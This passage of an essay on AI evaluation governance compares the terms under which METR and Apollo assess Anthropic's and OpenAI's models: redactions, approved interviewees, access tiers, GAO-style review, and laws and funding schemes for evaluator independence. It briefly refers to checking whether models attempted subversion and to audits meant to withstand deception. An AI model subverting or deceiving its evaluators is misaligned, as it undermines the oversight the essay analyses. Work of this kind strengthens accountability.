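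International Standard on Auditing 580 also requires financial auditors to get written confirmation from management that it has provided all the relevant information. If management refuses, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could likewise say that it cannot reach a conclusion on the claim in question. This would be worse for OpenAI than a sentence recording the refusal.

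If Apollo and OpenAI dispute a redaction or an attestation, Apollo's published remedy is to tell readers. This puts some pressure on OpenAI, since readers who learn that it refused to confirm a particular kind of statement will suspect the worst. But readers cannot settle the dispute because they have not seen the material, so someone outside both organisations would have to read it.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

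Anthropic had announced its own arrangement a month earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

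Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval, but subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
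| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. The tiers make the terms easier to understand, but a new evaluator still has an incentive to please the developer. Anthropic could weaken that incentive by publishing the conditions for moving up a tier in advance and limiting them to matters such as security and competence.

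Even without a veto, a developer can remove much of the evidence from a report. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..."

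METR disclosed all this at the top of the report. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol included nothing comparable. However, METR described Anthropic's right as covering any non-public information in the post, which sounds much broader than "narrowly defined".

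Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a more serious problem. Readers would have lost little by trusting METR's summary if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion. But another expert might have interpreted this evidence differently, and METR may have misinterpreted it even if its summary was honest.

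### Objections to scope and approved interviewees

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object to what the assessors can see. The terms limit Apollo to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that it gives the four organisations very different amounts of time and access.

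OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the company must be involved before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a model therefore can't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, which could easily deter people from speaking up after the October dismissals. The day before Anthropic announced its own arrangement, METR had proposed private interviews with staff.

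Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The pilot gives Apollo part of that access. Apollo can question intermediate versions of models and see the results of training runs, along with the available reasoning and the rewards the models received. But it needs permission to talk to OpenAI staff, which an employee studying the same questions would not need. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step toward broader access and disclosure.

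Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI also says it has a process for turning what assessors learn informally into official statements.

Her answer is fairly good for the claims Apollo agreed to test, since training records and flagged incidents are probably better evidence about whether a model attempted subversion than an informal conversation. Her answer is much weaker for problems nobody thought to put in the contract.

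A developer can give up some control over tests without giving away secrets. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies. A developer that can't see the prompts can't prepare its model for them, though it may still control what the evaluator publishes about the results.

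### Review without a right to block

An auditor can let the audited body review a report without letting it block the report. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, normally sends an agency a draft and gives it up to 30 days to comment. Section 718 of Title 31 of the US Code forbids GAO to delay a report because the agency fails to respond. It also requires GAO to give the draft, on request, to the members or committee of Congress that asked for the audit.

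GAO typically prints the agency's letter in the final report and responds to its objections. The same statute requires the report to disclose and explain any significant change to a finding, conclusion or recommendation that resulted from the agency's comments. METR did this voluntarily for one edit to its gpt-oss review. If every AI evaluator had to do it, readers would no longer depend on the evaluator's opinion of which changes were harmless.

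Even this rule would not cover some of what happened with the Hugging Face report, because the statute applies to findings, not to emphasis or tone. Printing the developer's comments would help more. If OpenAI had asked the investigators to soften a passage, readers could have seen the request and judged it.

When a report contains classified or otherwise sensitive information, GAO can publish a version without it, note the omission, and give the full version to people entitled to see it. The agencies that classify information therefore have some power over what the public reads. But members of Congress can usually find out what is missing, whereas no outside body has a general right to read what Anthropic removed from METR's report.

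| | GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | METR at Anthropic (October) | Apollo at OpenAI (November) | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the organisation under review block a finding? | Yes, if it relies on non-public information | No, for risks, incidents and practices | Not for being unfavourable | No |
| What can it remove? | Non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information and unattested staff statements | Classified or legally protected information |
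| What can readers learn about removals? | What METR put in a note that OpenAI approved | That they occurred, and METR's objections | How they affect the conclusions | That they occurred, and why |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Congress, by law |

Much of GAO's strength comes from law. It can sue for an agency's records, Congress funds it, and its head serves a single 15-year term. A developer could not give METR all of that in a contract, but it could agree to the 30-day limit, the printed comments and the list of changes. It could do so without exposing trade secrets, since it could leave them out of its comments.

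### Whether auditors would call the reports independent

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, often called the Yellow Book, governs audits of American public bodies and programmes. It lists circumstances that threaten an auditor's independence by exposing it to undue influence. They include outside interference in the choice of procedures, unreasonable limits on time, and anyone's authority to overrule the auditor on what the report should contain. An auditor has to reduce such threats to an acceptable level or treat its independence as impaired.

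The standards do not apply to METR, but the Sol report would have trouble meeting them because OpenAI had authority over content based on non-public information. METR's informal understanding with OpenAI is a weak safeguard. METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer to meeting the standards. Apollo's terms protect its conclusions but restrict whom it may interview, which an auditor would probably consider a limit on the scope of the work.

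The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the developer would rule out some other arrangements. Anthropic, for example, is working with Accenture, which announced a partnership with it in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture may be competent to test Claude, but it has an interest in Claude's reputation because it sells services built on the model.

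*Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI (an organisation that promotes such audits) published in January 2026, grades how much confidence an audit can provide. MINT notes that AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, formerly led work on policy research and AGI readiness at OpenAI, and that the paper has 47 co-authors. It defines four AI Assurance Levels:

1. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and still rely on the company for much of their information, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report.
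2. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the company as well as in a single system. The paper treats this as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
3. Level 3 continues in the same direction, with deeper checks and less need to trust the company.
4. At level 4, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, by methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them.

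Apollo's four months of work on four claims looks closest to level 1, although its access to training records goes beyond what most outside testers get. METR's access at Anthropic may be enough for parts of level 2. But the levels measure how sure the auditor can be, and readers of a heavily redacted report can't be as sure as the auditor. METR had unusually deep access for its November assessment, but most of its best evidence is missing from the public version. A published audit would need a second grade for how much of the evidence outsiders can check.

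METR's terms at Anthropic also roughly match the senior-staff access that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends, but Apollo's terms at OpenAI do not. Neither set of terms can correct the shared assumptions that Kalkar and colleagues worry about in their paper on independent verification organisations.

### What the laws say about the text

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to a rule on who controls publication. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to using qualified independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, for example, if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer searches early and can't find anyone qualified.

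Signatories must also include any available reports from those evaluators in the model report they send to the EU's AI Office, in a way that lets the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. This duty applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and a developer could argue that an NDA with an approval clause is one of those obligations. The public may also get only a summary of the model report. The code therefore favours evaluators who control their own findings but does not clearly forbid a contract that takes that control away.

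In the United States, the Illinois law on annual audits (SB 315) and the California law on verifiers (SB 813) deal more with who performs an audit than with who edits the report. AB 1405, as introduced in California in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Such a register could make an evaluator's reputation a better safeguard, because someone who discovered a slanted report would know where to take the evidence.

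A mandatory audit helps the public much less if the developer decides what to publish from it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Developers could have redacted trade secrets and material that endangered public safety, but the state's attorney general could have obtained the full report and checked whether a redaction really protected a secret. Apollo's and METR's agreements provide for no such outside reader. A contract could add one even without a law, for instance by letting the UK's AI Security Institute read disputed passages in confidence.

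### Who chooses and who pays

None of these contracts stops a developer from inviting a different evaluator next time. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully under a system that combined random assignment, central payment and rechecks.

The honesty condition from the earlier section shows why assignment and central payment could work well together. In that example, an evaluator's future work was worth 9, a candid report had a 20% chance of costing it that work, and shading the report brought an immediate gain of 1:

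| Arrangement | Lowest chance of exposure that keeps the evaluator honest |
|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | 31% |
| A central fund pays, but the developer chooses | 20% |
| A central body chooses, but the developer pays | 11% |
| A central body chooses and a central fund pays | Any chance at all |

The table is based on the assumptions that the immediate gain comes entirely from the developer's payment, and that a developer can punish candour only by choosing another evaluator. In practice, the developer could also be slow to hand over documents or unhelpful in interviews. Judging by the figures, a donor-funded evaluator such as METR seems to have already dealt with the easier half of the problem, which is payment by the developer.

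The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to supervise auditors after Enron, is a precedent for central funding. Listed companies and brokers have to pay fees that support it, and they can't withhold them because they dislike an inspection. AI developers could pay a similar levy into a fund for evaluators. Small evaluators would gain the most, since they could criticise a developer without losing the contract that pays their staff.

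Assignment has been harder to achieve. In 2010, the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have assigned rating agencies to structured products, so that issuers could no longer pick the agency that offered the best rating. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The commission published its study in 2012 but never set up such a system.

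There would also be few AI evaluators to assign, and a developer would be reluctant to show its training code to strangers picked at random. A public body could instead appoint an evaluator from a list of those that had passed a security check. The developer could object to a particular choice but would have to publish its reasons. The White House accord leaves the choice of evaluator to the companies.
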